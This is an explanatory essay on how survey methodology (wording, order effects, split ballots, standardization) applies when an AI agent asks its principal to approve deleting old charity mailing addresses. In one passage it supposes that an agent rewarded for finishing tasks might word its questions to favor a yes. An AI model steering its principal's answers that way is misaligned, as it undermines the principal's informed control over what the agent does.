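# How far survey methodology applies when an AI questions its own principal

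## How wording moves survey answers, and how an AI's questions to its principal differ

Survey methodology is the study of how to question people and how far to trust their answers. Since the early 1940s, its researchers have shown that changing one word, or the question just before, can shift a large sample's answers by ten percentage points or more, and they have developed routines to limit these shifts. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, sometimes has to question its principal, the person it acts for and whose wishes it should follow. That conversation is like a survey interview in some ways but not others, so it is uncertain how much of the survey research applies.

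Suppose an agent's principal runs a small charity and has told the agent to clean up the mailing list before Monday's appeal. The agent finds 4,000 addresses from which nobody has replied in three years and plans to delete them, but it asks first. It could write "Shall I go ahead and delete the 4,000 dead addresses?" or "Do you want to keep the 4,000 supporters who have been quiet lately?" It could also ask what to do with them without suggesting an answer, or ask about the cost of each mailing before raising the deletion. The addresses and the plan are the same in every version, but how the agent asks could change the principal's instruction unless the principal already has a firm view.

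The agent has to ask because the request was incomplete. "Clean up the list" doesn't specify whether cleaning includes deleting, whether a silent supporter counts as clutter, or whether the charity needs the old records for its accounts. Nobody writes instructions that cover every such point, and often the person giving them doesn't foresee the question. An agent that guessed would be following its own reading of the request. If its job is to follow the principal's intent, it must find out what the principal meant. Old emails and earlier choices may help, but they rarely cover the current case.

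### Marginals and the split-ballot experiment

A marginal is the percentage of a whole sample that gives a certain answer. If 620 of 1,000 people say no, the marginal for "no" is 62%. To find out whether wording matters, researchers run a split-ballot experiment, in which they divide a sample into random halves, give each half a different version of the question, and compare the marginals. Because the split is random, the halves should hold about the same mix of opinions, so a gap between their marginals that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

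Donald Rugg published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1941. He asked half the sample "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Anyone who would not allow such speeches should be willing to forbid them, so the two percentages should have matched. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% would not allow the speeches, but only 46% would forbid them. If each half had 500 people, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, and the 16-point gap would be about five times that.

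Other accounts of the same experiment give different figures. *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column by Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, gives 75% and 54%. These percentages probably leave out people with no opinion. If 17% of one half of the sample and 15% of the other had no opinion, leaving them out turns 62% into 62 out of 83, or 75%, and 46% into 46 out of 85, or 54%. The gap grows from 16 points to 21, although the answers are the same.

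Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 new samples, 6,344 participants in all, replacing "the United States" with the name of each participant's country. They found the effect again, and it was larger than in Rugg's original. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that it appeared in all 36 samples, across ten countries and seven languages. But it does not appear on every topic. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it, which is almost no difference. In the same survey, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. Frankovic describes double-digit gaps as the exception.

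One current explanation is that "forbid" is a harsh word, while "allow" can hint at approval, so the sentences are not exact opposites. Another is that people without strong opinions may say no to both forbidding and allowing. The charity's agent could run into the same problem. A principal who has hardly thought about the old addresses might answer "no, leave it" when asked about deleting them and "no, not really" when asked about keeping them.

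Order can matter even more. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley had interviewers ask Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send news home. When this question came first, 37% said yes, but 73% did when interviewers first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Most people wanted access for their own reporters, and after saying so they found it awkward to refuse the other side. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, with North Korea or another suitable country in place of Russia, the effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the samples. Most of the samples had fewer than 200 people, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. The effect was clear in the pooled data, and Silber and colleagues note that it varied between samples no more than chance would produce.

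The effect of an earlier question often depends on how people answered it. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) found this for four of the six order effects it examined in American surveys. For example, among people who called their marriage very happy, 56.1% also called themselves very happy in general if the marriage question came first, against 47.5% if it came second. Among people with less happy marriages, the figures were 11.5% and 8.8%. Likewise, in the reporter questions, hearing about Russian reporters first lowered support for American reporters in the Soviet Union only among people who opposed letting the Russians in.

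### Four steps from question to answer

Psychologists commonly divide answering a survey question into four steps. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes a person interpreting the question and working out its intent (comprehension), searching memory for relevant information (retrieval), combining that information into a single judgement (judgement), and translating the judgement into one of the answers on offer (response). *The Psychology of Survey Response*, by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, splits these steps further. According to Effortmark's *Book review*, it includes linking key terms to concepts under comprehension, and filling in missing details under retrieval.

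Wording can affect every step of answering. The charity's principal has to decide whether "dead" means that messages bounce or that nobody writes back. "Supporters who have been quiet lately" prompts the principal to recall people, perhaps one donor who returned after five years, while "dead addresses" brings wasted money to mind. The principal then bases a judgement on whatever they have recalled. Finally, they have to fit their answer to the form of the question, and a yes-or-no question has no room for "only the ones that bounce". Respondents could volunteer an answer outside the list, but Krosnick reports that they generally choose among the options offered even when the best answer is missing.

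People do not always take all four steps with care. Krosnick calls settling for a good enough answer *satisficing*. A person may think less hard at each step, or skip retrieval and judgement and pick whatever looks reasonable. Satisficing becomes more likely as the question gets harder and as the person's ability or motivation falls. One symptom is a preference for certain positions in a list. The order effects that researchers have found favour early options when people read the list, and usually late options when they hear it. So when an agent lists three plans on a screen, the top one may have an advantage.

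Another symptom is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with an assertion regardless of its content. Krosnick's review reports that, on average across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with an assertion but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. If people had answered consistently, the two figures would have been equal. Answers to contradictory statements, such as enjoying socializing and not enjoying it, should also have a strong negative correlation, but across more than 40 studies the average correlation was only −0.22. Yes-or-no questions, such as an AI's "Shall I go ahead?", have the same weakness as agree-or-disagree questions.

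Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, cannot explain Rugg's result. It would have raised the share willing to forbid the speeches and lowered the share refusing to allow them, but Rugg found that more people refused to allow the speeches than were willing to forbid them. The force of the word "forbid" must have outweighed any such tendency. So a general tendency to say yes does not predict how people will answer a particular question.

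### Answers as a sample of considerations

The four steps do not explain why the same person, hearing the same words twice, so often gives two answers. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, start from interviews six months apart in which only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, when about 30% would have done so by chance. Their explanation rests on the *consideration*, which they define as a reason for favouring one side of an issue rather than another. They make three assumptions:

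- Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- They answer by averaging over the considerations that are salient at that moment.
- Which ones are salient is partly a matter of chance, with an advantage for whatever the person has thought about recently.

Zaller and Feldman imagine someone with 80% of their considerations on one side. If this person answers from one consideration drawn at random, they choose that side 80% of the time, and two separate answers agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they drew three considerations and went with the majority, they would choose that side about 90% of the time, and two answers would agree about 81% of the time. Thinking longer makes the answer steadier without changing the mix of considerations. An earlier question or a loaded word changes which considerations the person draws.

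One of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, called emphatically for more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman also had interviewers ask several hundred people what came to mind about three policy issues. When people had to stop and think before answering, roughly 75% showed some sign of conflict. People whose remarks all favored one side across both interviews mostly repeated their answer, but consistency within a single interview hardly predicted whether the answer would last. The teacher sounded certain both times, and a principal who replies "yes, delete them" without hesitation may also give a different answer later.

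The account also predicts whom question order should sway. Zaller and Feldman cite an experiment by Tourangeau and colleagues in which order changed the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue they called very important, but not those of other respondents. The shifts ranged from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending and averaged 19. The evidence for the account is limited, because coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the remarks, and a correlation between what people say they were thinking and how they answered does not prove that the thoughts produced the answer. Some psychologists hold that people often recall a view they formed earlier instead of building one on the spot. Researchers also disagree about whether a true answer lies underneath the fluctuations.

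### Five differences between a survey and a consultation

The agent at the charity has only one respondent, so it cannot split a sample between the two versions and compare the marginals. Asking the second version afterwards does not solve this, because the principal has already read and answered the first, and an order effect would influence the second answer.

The agent also composes its question about the 4,000 addresses during the conversation, and nobody has tested the wording. Survey designers settle their wording in advance, try it out in a few practice interviews, and have interviewers read it identically to everyone, so that differences between answers reflect differences between people. But the agent can use the principal's own vocabulary, which is impossible in a questionnaire for a thousand strangers.

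An AI agent can follow up much more freely than a traditional survey interviewer, who had to tell a puzzled respondent something like "whatever it means to you." The agent can explain what it counts as a dead address, ask why the principal wants those addresses removed, or repeat back what it has understood. The wording of each follow-up can also affect the answer, and the principal reads it after everything else the agent has shown them.

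The agent may have a stake in the answer, meaning that it gains or loses something depending on what the principal says. An interviewer reading out Rugg's question had little reason to care how people answered. Some poll sponsors do care, so the difference is one of degree. But if developers trained an agent with rewards for finishing tasks, a yes lets it finish and a no may not, and the agent also words the question. It would take an experiment to find out whether a particular agent words its questions to favor a yes.

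The answer also authorizes an action by the questioner. A careless yes in a survey is one response among a thousand, and a careless no may offset it, but when the principal carelessly says yes, the agent deletes 4,000 addresses. This could improve the answer, since Krosnick lists the belief that one's answers will have useful consequences among the things that motivate people to think. It may not, because Krosnick also lists fatigue as something that lowers motivation. People delegate work to save effort, and by the twentieth approval request in a day, a principal may be reading very little of what the agent writes.

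### What is in dispute

On one view, people answer questions through the same psychological process in any setting. A principal reading a message from an agent still has to interpret it, search memory, form a judgement and reply, and none of those steps depends on being in a formal survey. Krosnick emphasizes that survey respondents rely on the conventions of everyday conversation to work out what a question means, so findings about surveys are partly findings about ordinary talk. Klein and colleagues provide the best quantitative evidence for this view. They found that whether people took part in a laboratory or online, in the United States or abroad, had little systematic influence on the effects they studied. They concluded that the size of an effect depends much more on which effect it is than on where researchers test it.

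A critic could object that these numbers and safeguards belong to the survey setting. Rugg's 16 points describe strangers giving one answer on a subject that many had seldom considered. Zaller and Feldman expect steadier answers on matters close to people's daily concerns, and the head of a charity may know its mailing list very well. Some wording effects do not even hold across countries. In a 1974 American survey, 65.8% approved of allowing a speaker against religion to speak, but 71.7% approved when the question asked whether the speaker "should be allowed the freedom to speak". When Silber and colleagues repeated this with 23,370 people in eleven countries, the effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands but not in the other six. They attribute the pattern to how much each country's culture prizes freedom. Split ballots and identical scripts also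 require many respondents. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, adds that the cognitive account of answering neglects motivational and social sources of error. A questioner with a stake in the reply and the power to act on it could introduce both.

The case for a shared mechanism is the stronger of the two, as far as it goes. It would be surprising if wording and question order had no effect on a principal with mixed views. Even the country differences fit this case, since a word can only bring to mind considerations that people already hold. But it doesn't justify applying a figure such as 16 points to an AI's questions to its principal. Klein and colleagues varied the place and the population, while every participant followed the same fixed script on a computer. None of their 36 samples faced a questioner who could rephrase, follow up and then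 act on the answer.

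## What a shift in percentages says about one person

Suppose researchers tested the charity agent's question on a thousand heads of small charities. They asked half of them "Shall I go ahead and delete the 4,000 dead addresses?" (wording A) and asked the other half the same question with "quiet supporters" in place of "dead addresses" (wording B). Suppose 60% said yes to wording A and 50% to wording B. It seems to follow that wording B would make the agent's own principal less likely to agree. Anyone who applies a survey finding to a single person reasons this way.

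### The steps from a sample to a principal

The argument runs as follows:

1. In the experiment, the share saying yes was 10 points lower with wording B.
2. So among heads of small charities in general, wording B lowers the share saying yes by about 10 points.
3. The principal is the head of a small charity.
4. So wording B makes this principal less likely to say yes.

The gap found among the thousand participants applies to charity heads in general only if the sample was fair and the gap is too large to be due to chance. With 500 people in each half, the true gap probably lies between 4 and 16 points. We can count the principal as one more member of that population only if the setting makes little difference, but the participants had no real addresses to lose.

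The conclusion needs further support because it moves from a percentage to a person, and "less likely" can then mean two things. It can mean the odds an outsider should give. If the agent knows only that its principal runs a small charity, it should put the chance of a yes at 60% with wording A and 50% with wording B. That inference is sound, but the odds reflect the agent's ignorance, and they would change if it learned that the principal complained about postage last week. "Less likely" can also mean that reading "quiet supporters" weakens the principal's own inclination to agree. The experiment supports this claim only if the wording affects everyone, or at least people like this principal, and the two percentages don't show whether it does.

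### Net change and gross change

Suppose each person has an answer they would give to wording A and one they would give to wording B. The 10 points are the *net change*, which is the percentage who would go from yes to no minus the percentage who would go from no to yes. The *gross change* is the sum of those two percentages. It is the share of people whose answer depends on the wording, and it can be much larger than the net change.

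At one extreme, nobody moves against the trend, and 10 people in 100 depend on the wording:

| | Yes to B | No to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| No to A | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

At the other, 50 people go from yes to no and 40 go from no to yes, so 90 in 100 depend on it:

| | Yes to B | No to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to A | 10 | 50 | 60 |
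| No to A | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Everything in between is possible too. If *s* percent would say no to wording A but yes to wording B, then 10 + *s* percent must say yes to A but no to B, and the gross change is 10 + 2*s*. Since 40% say no to A, *s* can be anything from 0 to 40.

Both tables have the same totals, and a split ballot measures only the totals. Nobody answers both versions, so no participant can be placed in one of the four inner cells. A larger sample would estimate the totals more precisely but leave the cells as uncertain as before. Rugg's experiment on speeches against democracy has the same limitation. Since 62% refused to allow the speeches and 46% were willing to forbid them, the share whose answer depended on the verb could have been anywhere from 16% to 92%.

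Suppose the principal has said yes to wording A, and the agent wonders whether wording B would also have produced a yes. In the table with the fewest switchers, 50 of the 60 people who say yes to A also say yes to B (83%). In the table with the most, 10 of the 60 do (17%). The published result is compatible with both tables, so the agent can't determine from it whether the principal would probably have given the same instruction under wording B.

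More detailed data can narrow the range. Suppose half of the charity heads have deleted old addresses before, and 90% of that half say yes to A and 85% to B. At least 75% of them must say yes to both, so the wording can change the answers of at most 25%. If the figures for the other half are 30% and 15%, at least 55% must say no to both, so the wording can change the answers of at most 45%. The overall percentages are still 60 and 50, but the upper limit for the whole sample has fallen from 90% to 35%. Anything that predicts people's answers well, such as what they did last time, helps in this way.

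Researchers can also assume that nobody moves against the trend, which fixes the gross change at 10%. This is plausible for some wordings, since the harsh sound of "forbid" probably wouldn't make anyone keener on forbidding. It is less plausible for "quiet supporters", which might remind one principal of a loyal donor and another of people who took the free calendar and never donated.

### A few switchers or many small shifts

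The tables treat each person's answer to each wording as fixed. If people are less consistent, the same percentages could arise because every charity head has a 60% chance of saying yes to wording A and a 50% chance of saying yes to wording B. In that case, the wording affects everybody slightly, and there is no separate group of switchers.

*Ecological fallacy*, an online article on research methods, has an example of the same ambiguity. About 1% of a sample of teenagers report having had a panic attack in the past two weeks. A few teenagers may have attacks often while most never have one, so the figure does not mean that any given teenager has a 1% chance of an attack in any two weeks.

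The two explanations have different consequences for the charity's principal. If 10% of people always switch and the rest never do, there is a 90% chance that the wording makes no difference to this principal's answer and a 10% chance that it decides whether the addresses are kept. It would then help the agent to know which kind of person it serves. If everyone's probability shifts a little, the wording affects every principal, but the main worry is that answers vary even when the wording stays the same. Someone who said yes to wording A would say yes to wording B half the time, but would say yes to wording A again only 60% of the time.

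Researchers could separate the explanations by questioning the same people on two occasions, far enough apart for them to forget their earlier answer. The percentages who would change their answer are:

| | 10% always switch, the rest never do | Everyone has a 60% chance of yes to A, 50% to B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A both times | 0% | 48% |
| Wording A, then wording B | 10% | 50% |

If an experiment gave everyone version A and then version B, and half of them changed their answer, the new wording would seem to have swayed half the sample, even though 48% would have changed without it. Such a study needs a comparison group that gets the same version twice.

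Zaller and Feldman found that people's answers are unstable, which fits small shifts in each person's probability of giving an answer better than a fixed group who switch. The shifts need not be equal, since a word that brings different considerations to mind should most affect someone who is torn.

### Experiments on the same people

McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, argue that psychologists often base claims about people in general on averages. They asked 588 members of the public and 244 researchers about sentences of the form "people judged X as better than Y". For a simple comparison, 81% of the public and 73% of the researchers took the sentence to describe more than half of a study's participants. Readers would probably read "people are less willing to delete supporters" the same way, although in the invented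 experiment it might describe only one person in ten.

McManus and colleagues then reanalysed experiments from ten publications in which each participant had responded to every condition, so they could count how many individuals followed the reported pattern. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, with most figures between 20% and 40%. In the lowest case, 3 of 97 participants matched a published claim about how people judge those who help strangers instead of friends or relatives.

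These numbers do not show how common the problem is, because the team was looking for examples of it. Most of the patterns also had several parts, and a participant had to match every part. If a pattern has three independent parts and each holds for 70% of people, only 34% will show the whole pattern. A wording effect has a single part, a difference between two answers, so more people may well show it. None of the experiments compared two wordings of a survey question.

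McManus and colleagues also consider an argument for relying on the group result. In one of their own studies, about 30% of participants followed the group pattern and about 13% followed the next most common one, so the group pattern is the best guess about a new person. This argument is good, but it may not support the survey result when the subject is wording. In the table with the fewest switchers, the most common pattern is no change, found in 90 people in 100. The best single guess would then be that the principal gives the same answer to either wording.

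Giving everyone both versions can hide an effect that each wording has on its own. McManus and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Birnbaum in which one group rated how large 9 is, another group rated 221, and 9 got the higher rating. People presumably compared 9 with other small numbers and 221 with other three-digit ones. Nobody who saw both numbers would call 9 the larger, so McManus and colleagues prefer to have each participant judge both. This preference is harder to defend for survey wording, because a charity head who reads both questions will probably notice that they concern the same 4,000 records and try to answer consistently. The agent's principal will see only one of the questions, as people do in a split ballot. Leaving a long gap between the questions reduces the problem, but it also gives people time to change their minds for other reasons.

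### Whether group findings apply to individuals

Some psychologists object more generally to applying group findings to individuals. Peter Molenaar set out this objection in a 2004 manifesto, using the idea of *ergodicity* from thermodynamics. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, list two conditions for a process to be ergodic. It must be *stationary*, meaning that its statistical properties, such as its average and spread, stay the same over time. It must also be *homogeneous*, meaning that those properties are the same for every person. When both conditions hold, studying many people on one occasion gives the same statistics as studying one person on many occasions.

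Few psychological processes are close to ergodic. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* points out that if smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everyone in it would smoke for 20% of their life. Even the direction of a relationship can differ between a population and an individual. Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones because they are better typists, but any one typist makes more errors when speeding up. Molenaar and Campbell conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that analyses of differences between people can only rarely be applied to the individual.

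In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) used six existing datasets in which people had reported their moods, or had their heart activity recorded, dozens or hundreds of times. They calculated the same statistics across people at one moment and across moments within one person. The averages agreed for 14 of 15 variables, but the typical value of the correlation agreed in four of nine cases.

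In one dataset, 78 people rated their feelings four times a day for a month. The correlation between low mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.75 across people but 0.47 within a person. The individual correlations also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.07 for the group correlations. Across all nine comparisons, the individual figures were 2.09 to 4 times as spread out as the group figures.

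A group correlation is steadier than an individual one because it pools dozens of people, but the individual correlations vary too widely for the spread to be mostly noise. With about 130 reports per person, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 if everyone had shared the same underlying correlation. *Person, Population, Mechanism*, a later discussion of these data, notes that fear and avoidance always went together in the comparisons between people, while some individuals showed no such link and a few showed the reverse.

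In their reply, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried accept the data but not the claim that group findings apply to individuals only if a process is ergodic. Ergodicity guarantees that the group and individual levels match, but they can also match in part once researchers account for how people differ or change. Adolf and Fried call this *conditional equivalence*. For instance, charity heads might differ widely in how they respond to "quiet supporters", while those who have previously deleted old addresses all respond alike. A finding about that subgroup would then apply to each of its members.

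Adolf and Fried add that an experiment can deal with differences between people by design, because random assignment balances even the differences that nobody has measured. The typing reversal, for example, arises because fast and slow typists differ in skill, which random assignment would balance. The evidence on survey wording has this advantage because it comes from randomized experiments. But Adolf and Fried say that randomization allows researchers to interpret an effect within "(the average) person", provided that things are stable over time. The agent's principal may not be average, so the effect may be different for that person.

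We can learn something about individuals from a split ballot, so *Statistics is not measurement* takes the original objection too far when it holds that variation between people is uninformative about variation within them. For example, 60% might say yes to one wording and 50% to another. If each person's answer to each wording is fixed, the wording decides the answer for at least one person in ten, and more people move from yes to no than from no to yes. If answers are a matter of probability, the average probability of a yes is 10 points lower with the second wording. Neither result identifies which individuals are affected.

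*Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) describes how group data can inform conclusions about individuals indirectly, by supporting a theory. Researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers, not by following single smokers under experimental control. The comparisons supported a theory about what happens inside a body, and that theory applies to individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck regard this inference as weaker than a direct statistical one, because a pattern in the data only narrows down which theories could be true. Researchers can use wording effects in the same way, as evidence about how people interpret a question and what it brings to mind.

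### Similar effects in different groups

Research on persuasion gives the best evidence that words often have similar effects on men and women, or on Republicans and Democrats. If individuals differed greatly in how they respond to words, one might expect these groups to differ too. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) argues that when people from different groups are given the same persuasive information, their views move in the same direction and by about the same amount, even if they started far apart. Coppock says the strong form of this claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is easy to refute. The weak form is that the same information never moves one group towards it and another away from it, and none of the experiments in the book found an exception.

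In one of these experiments, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, then asked everyone's opinion of the tax on a seven-point scale. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Both parties moved towards the article in both samples, but the difference between them online was larger than chance would readily explain.

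Larger collections of experiments show much the same. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared 27 experiments with their replications, using 101,745 individual responses, and found that effects were mostly similar across subgroups. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments and found that the effects were small whoever was watching.

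This is a serious argument for transfer. If the effect of a message hardly depends on party, age or education, then knowing these things about a principal gives little reason to expect an unusual response. The critics mostly question how much "parallel" covers. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist John Sides asked whether two parties are still moving in parallel if one moves two or three times as far. James Druckman noted that the book does not explore how people differ in their ability and motivation to think about a message. Given how satisficing works, a survey researcher would expect those differences to matter most.

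Question wording also differs from persuasive information. An article on tax contains arguments, whereas the phrase "quiet supporters" adds no fact about the addresses. Coppock excludes messages about which groups support a policy because they can push members of rival parties in opposite directions. A loaded word may sometimes work like such a message by signalling whose side the questioner is on.

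Even if two groups respond identically to a change in wording, the people in them may not. Suppose the new wording reduced the share answering yes from 60% to 50% among both Republican and Democratic charity heads. Within each party, 50 people in 100 could have gone from yes to no and 40 from no to yes. The answers of nine people in ten would then depend on the wording, and almost half of those people would have moved against the trend. Dividing the sample by age or education as well wouldn't solve this, because each subgroup result is also an average. A person's sensitivity to a word might depend on something no survey recorded, such as whether an old donor had telephoned that morning.

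### What the agent can expect of its principal

The direction of a survey effect does carry over to one person, as a prior expectation. If the choice between the two wordings changes the principal's answer at all, wording B is more likely to be the one that gets a no. The probability depends on the unknown cells. It is 100% if nobody moved against the trend, but only 56% (50 cases out of 90) in the table with the most switchers. The agent should hold the expectation more firmly when there is good reason to think the word pushes everyone the same way, and should drop it if the principal's own remarks point against it.

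The mechanism applies better to one person, because it describes what happens in one mind. It also lets the agent use what it knows about this person. If the principal has a written policy of deleting addresses after two silent years, the phrase "quiet supporters" should have little effect. If the principal has said both that the list costs too much and that old donors sometimes come back, the agent should expect the wording to matter, perhaps by far more than 10 points.

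The 10-point figure does not apply to any one person. To measure how the two wordings affect one person, a researcher would need that person to answer each of them many times, with no memory of earlier answers and no change of circumstances. The researcher would need about 200 answers to each wording for a shift from 60% to 50% to be twice its standard error, but the charity's agent will get only one answer to one wording.

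## Survey safeguards that depend on asking everyone the same thing

Survey researchers can't measure how a wording affects a single respondent either. Their main answer is *standardization*, which means asking everyone the same questions in the same words and order. Houtkoop-Steenstra explains the reasoning in *Interaction and the Standardized Survey Interview*, drawing heavily on a 1990 book by Fowler and Mangione, two well-known advocates of the practice. If researchers treat every respondent identically, the treatment can't be what makes the answers differ, so they can attribute the differences to the respondents.

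Suppose two heads of charities rate how willing they are to delete old addresses, on a scale from 0 to 100. With neutral wording, they would say 70 and 40. The interviewer says "dead addresses" to both, which adds 8 points to each rating, so they say 78 and 48. The gap is still 30 because both ratings rose by the same amount. If the second person had heard "quiet supporters" instead, and that phrase had lowered the rating by 8 points, the ratings would have been 78 and 32. The gap would have grown to 46, with 16 of those points caused by the interviewer's change of wording.

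Standardization therefore protects comparisons between people, but not the level of any one answer. The charity's agent needs the level, because it has to find out whether its principal is at 70 or 78, and it has no second principal to compare. Even a comparison between two people is safe only if the phrase shifts both their answers by the same amount, which a split ballot cannot establish.

The level can mislead in surveys too. In the 1970s, pollsters asked British people whether they accepted the government's recommendation that the country should "come out of" the Common Market, and the side in favour of membership led by 0.2 points. When the question said "stay in", that side led by 18.2 points. Even if interviewers had read the same version identically to everyone, the size of the majority would have depended on which version the researchers chose. Fowler and Mangione accept that a survey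 is a tool for producing statistics about a population, and that one person's answer matters only as a contribution to the total.

### Fixed wording

Under Fowler and Mangione's rules, interviewers read each question exactly as worded, in the set order, and add nothing. They also explain this to respondents at the start, "so that every respondent in the survey is answering the same questions". In practice, interviewers often depart from the script. Houtkoop-Steenstra cites a study of taped interviews in which interviewers asked more than 30% of the questions in ways the rules did not allow. In another, when interviewers had a list of answer options to read, they left some out 42% of the time.

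Software can be stricter. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, describe an AI telephone interviewer that they built to keep to the exact wording of a questionnaire with up to 123 questions. An agent that composes its own questions does so because its developers allowed it to, and they could give it a template instead:

*I plan to [action] [items]. Should I go ahead, do something else, or leave them as they are?*

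The template would stop the agent from choosing between "Shall I go ahead?" and "Do you want to keep them?" based on the answer it expected. But the agent would still fill in the brackets, and could write either "delete 4,000 dead addresses" or "delete 4,000 supporters' records". The developers would have to foresee every task to fix those words too and test them in advance.

A template would have one use with a single respondent, which is to track their answers over time. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises researchers tracking opinion to use identical wording in a similar context. If an agent asks about inactive addresses every quarter in the same words, and the principal says yes in March and no in June, the wording did not cause the change. The principal may have changed their mind or thought of different things on the two days. The messages before the question will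 also differ, and the agent controls those much less than a survey designer controls a questionnaire.

Whether the same words mean the same thing to different people is a further dispute, and Houtkoop-Steenstra is among those who deny it.

### Random order and split ballots

Researchers often cannot find a question order that has no effect on the answers. In December 2008, Pew asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. When the question came straight after one about President Bush's performance, 88% said they were dissatisfied, compared with 78% when that question did not come first. If Pew had given each order to a random half of one large sample, the result would have averaged about 83%, but every respondent would still have answered in one order or the other. According to Pew, randomizing does not eliminate the effect of earlier questions,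 but it spreads the bias randomly.

Spreading it can be enough when researchers want to compare the items in a list. Suppose the charity's agent offers three plans for the old addresses, and the plan at the top of the screen gains 10 percentage points at the expense of the other two, which lose 5 each. Without any advantage from position, 40% of charity heads would choose to delete the addresses, 35% to archive them and 25% to keep them. The percentages choosing each plan would then be:

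| Plan at the top | Delete | Archive | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Archive | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Keep | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Average of the three | 40 | 35 | 25 |

If each of the three plans appears at the top of the list for a third of a large sample, the advantage of being listed first cancels out in the averages. A researcher who reported only those averages would be correct about charity heads in general.

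The agent's principal sees only one list. If the random draw puts "keep" at the top, the principal answers under the conditions in the third row, where "keep" does as well as "delete", and no other respondent sees a different order that would offset the effect. The draw is fair because each plan has the same chance of the advantage, but one plan still gets it, and the agent acts on the resulting answer.

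Randomizing does help over a long series of decisions. If the agent presents 300 such lists in a year, "delete" will be at the top of about 100 of them, so its position will not repeatedly push the principal towards deletion, as it would if the agent always listed its own proposal first. A shuffle that the agent cannot influence also prevents it from putting a plan that suits it at the top. But listing "keep" first in May does not help a principal who regrets deleting the donor list in March.

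Some answer lists have a natural order that respondents need, such as a scale from "excellent" to "poor". Pew does not shuffle these lists but may reverse them for half the sample. In a question on abortion, half the respondents saw answers from "legal in all cases" to "illegal in all cases", and the other half saw the reverse. This also balances the order across the sample, though each respondent still sees only one direction.

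Split ballots use the same random division to measure how wording affects answers. In a 2005 Pew survey, 51% favoured letting doctors give dying patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors help them in "committing suicide". An agent with one principal cannot run such a test. Only its developer could, by giving two versions of a template to random halves of several thousand principals and comparing how many approve. If one version produced more approvals on average, the developer could avoid it or investigate why.

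### Neutral probes and neutral feedback

Answers often don't fit the question, so interviewers have to follow up with a *probe*, a request for more or clearer information. Fowler and Mangione require probes to be non-directive, meaning they must not raise the chance of one answer over another. By their standard, any probe a person can answer with "yes" or "no" is directive. Interviewers must also avoid approving or disapproving of what a respondent says.

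*General Interviewer Techniques* (Schaeffer, Dykema and colleagues, 2019) turns these rules into interviewer training. After a usable answer, the interviewer can say "Thank you" or "Okay", or praise the form of the answer with "Thank you for giving an exact number". After an unclear answer to a yes-or-no question, the interviewer can use a balanced follow-up, "So would you say 'yes' or 'no'?" The slides also list a follow-up that seeks confirmation, "So you would say 'yes,' is that correct?" The second is more efficient when the respondent has nearly said yes, but it invites the respondent to agree with the interviewer's guess.

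The strict rules also forbid interviewers from explaining a question. Under the rules that Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) describe, an interviewer who is asked "What do you mean by that?" can only repeat the question or the answer options, or leave the meaning to the respondent. Some organizations let interviewers read out a prepared definition to anyone who asks. *Clarifying Question Meaning* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) points out that even this is not strictly standardized, since only some respondents get the definition. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) states the general principle that interviewers may not give information about a question to some respondents unless they give it to all.

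That principle does not apply to a single principal. If the charity's director asks what "dead" means, the agent can explain that nobody at those addresses has replied in three years without treating any other respondent unequally. The explanation may change the director's answer, and so may learning that 300 of the addresses belong to people who once gave by standing order. A survey interviewer would have to withhold both facts, but the agent's principal needs them to make the decision.

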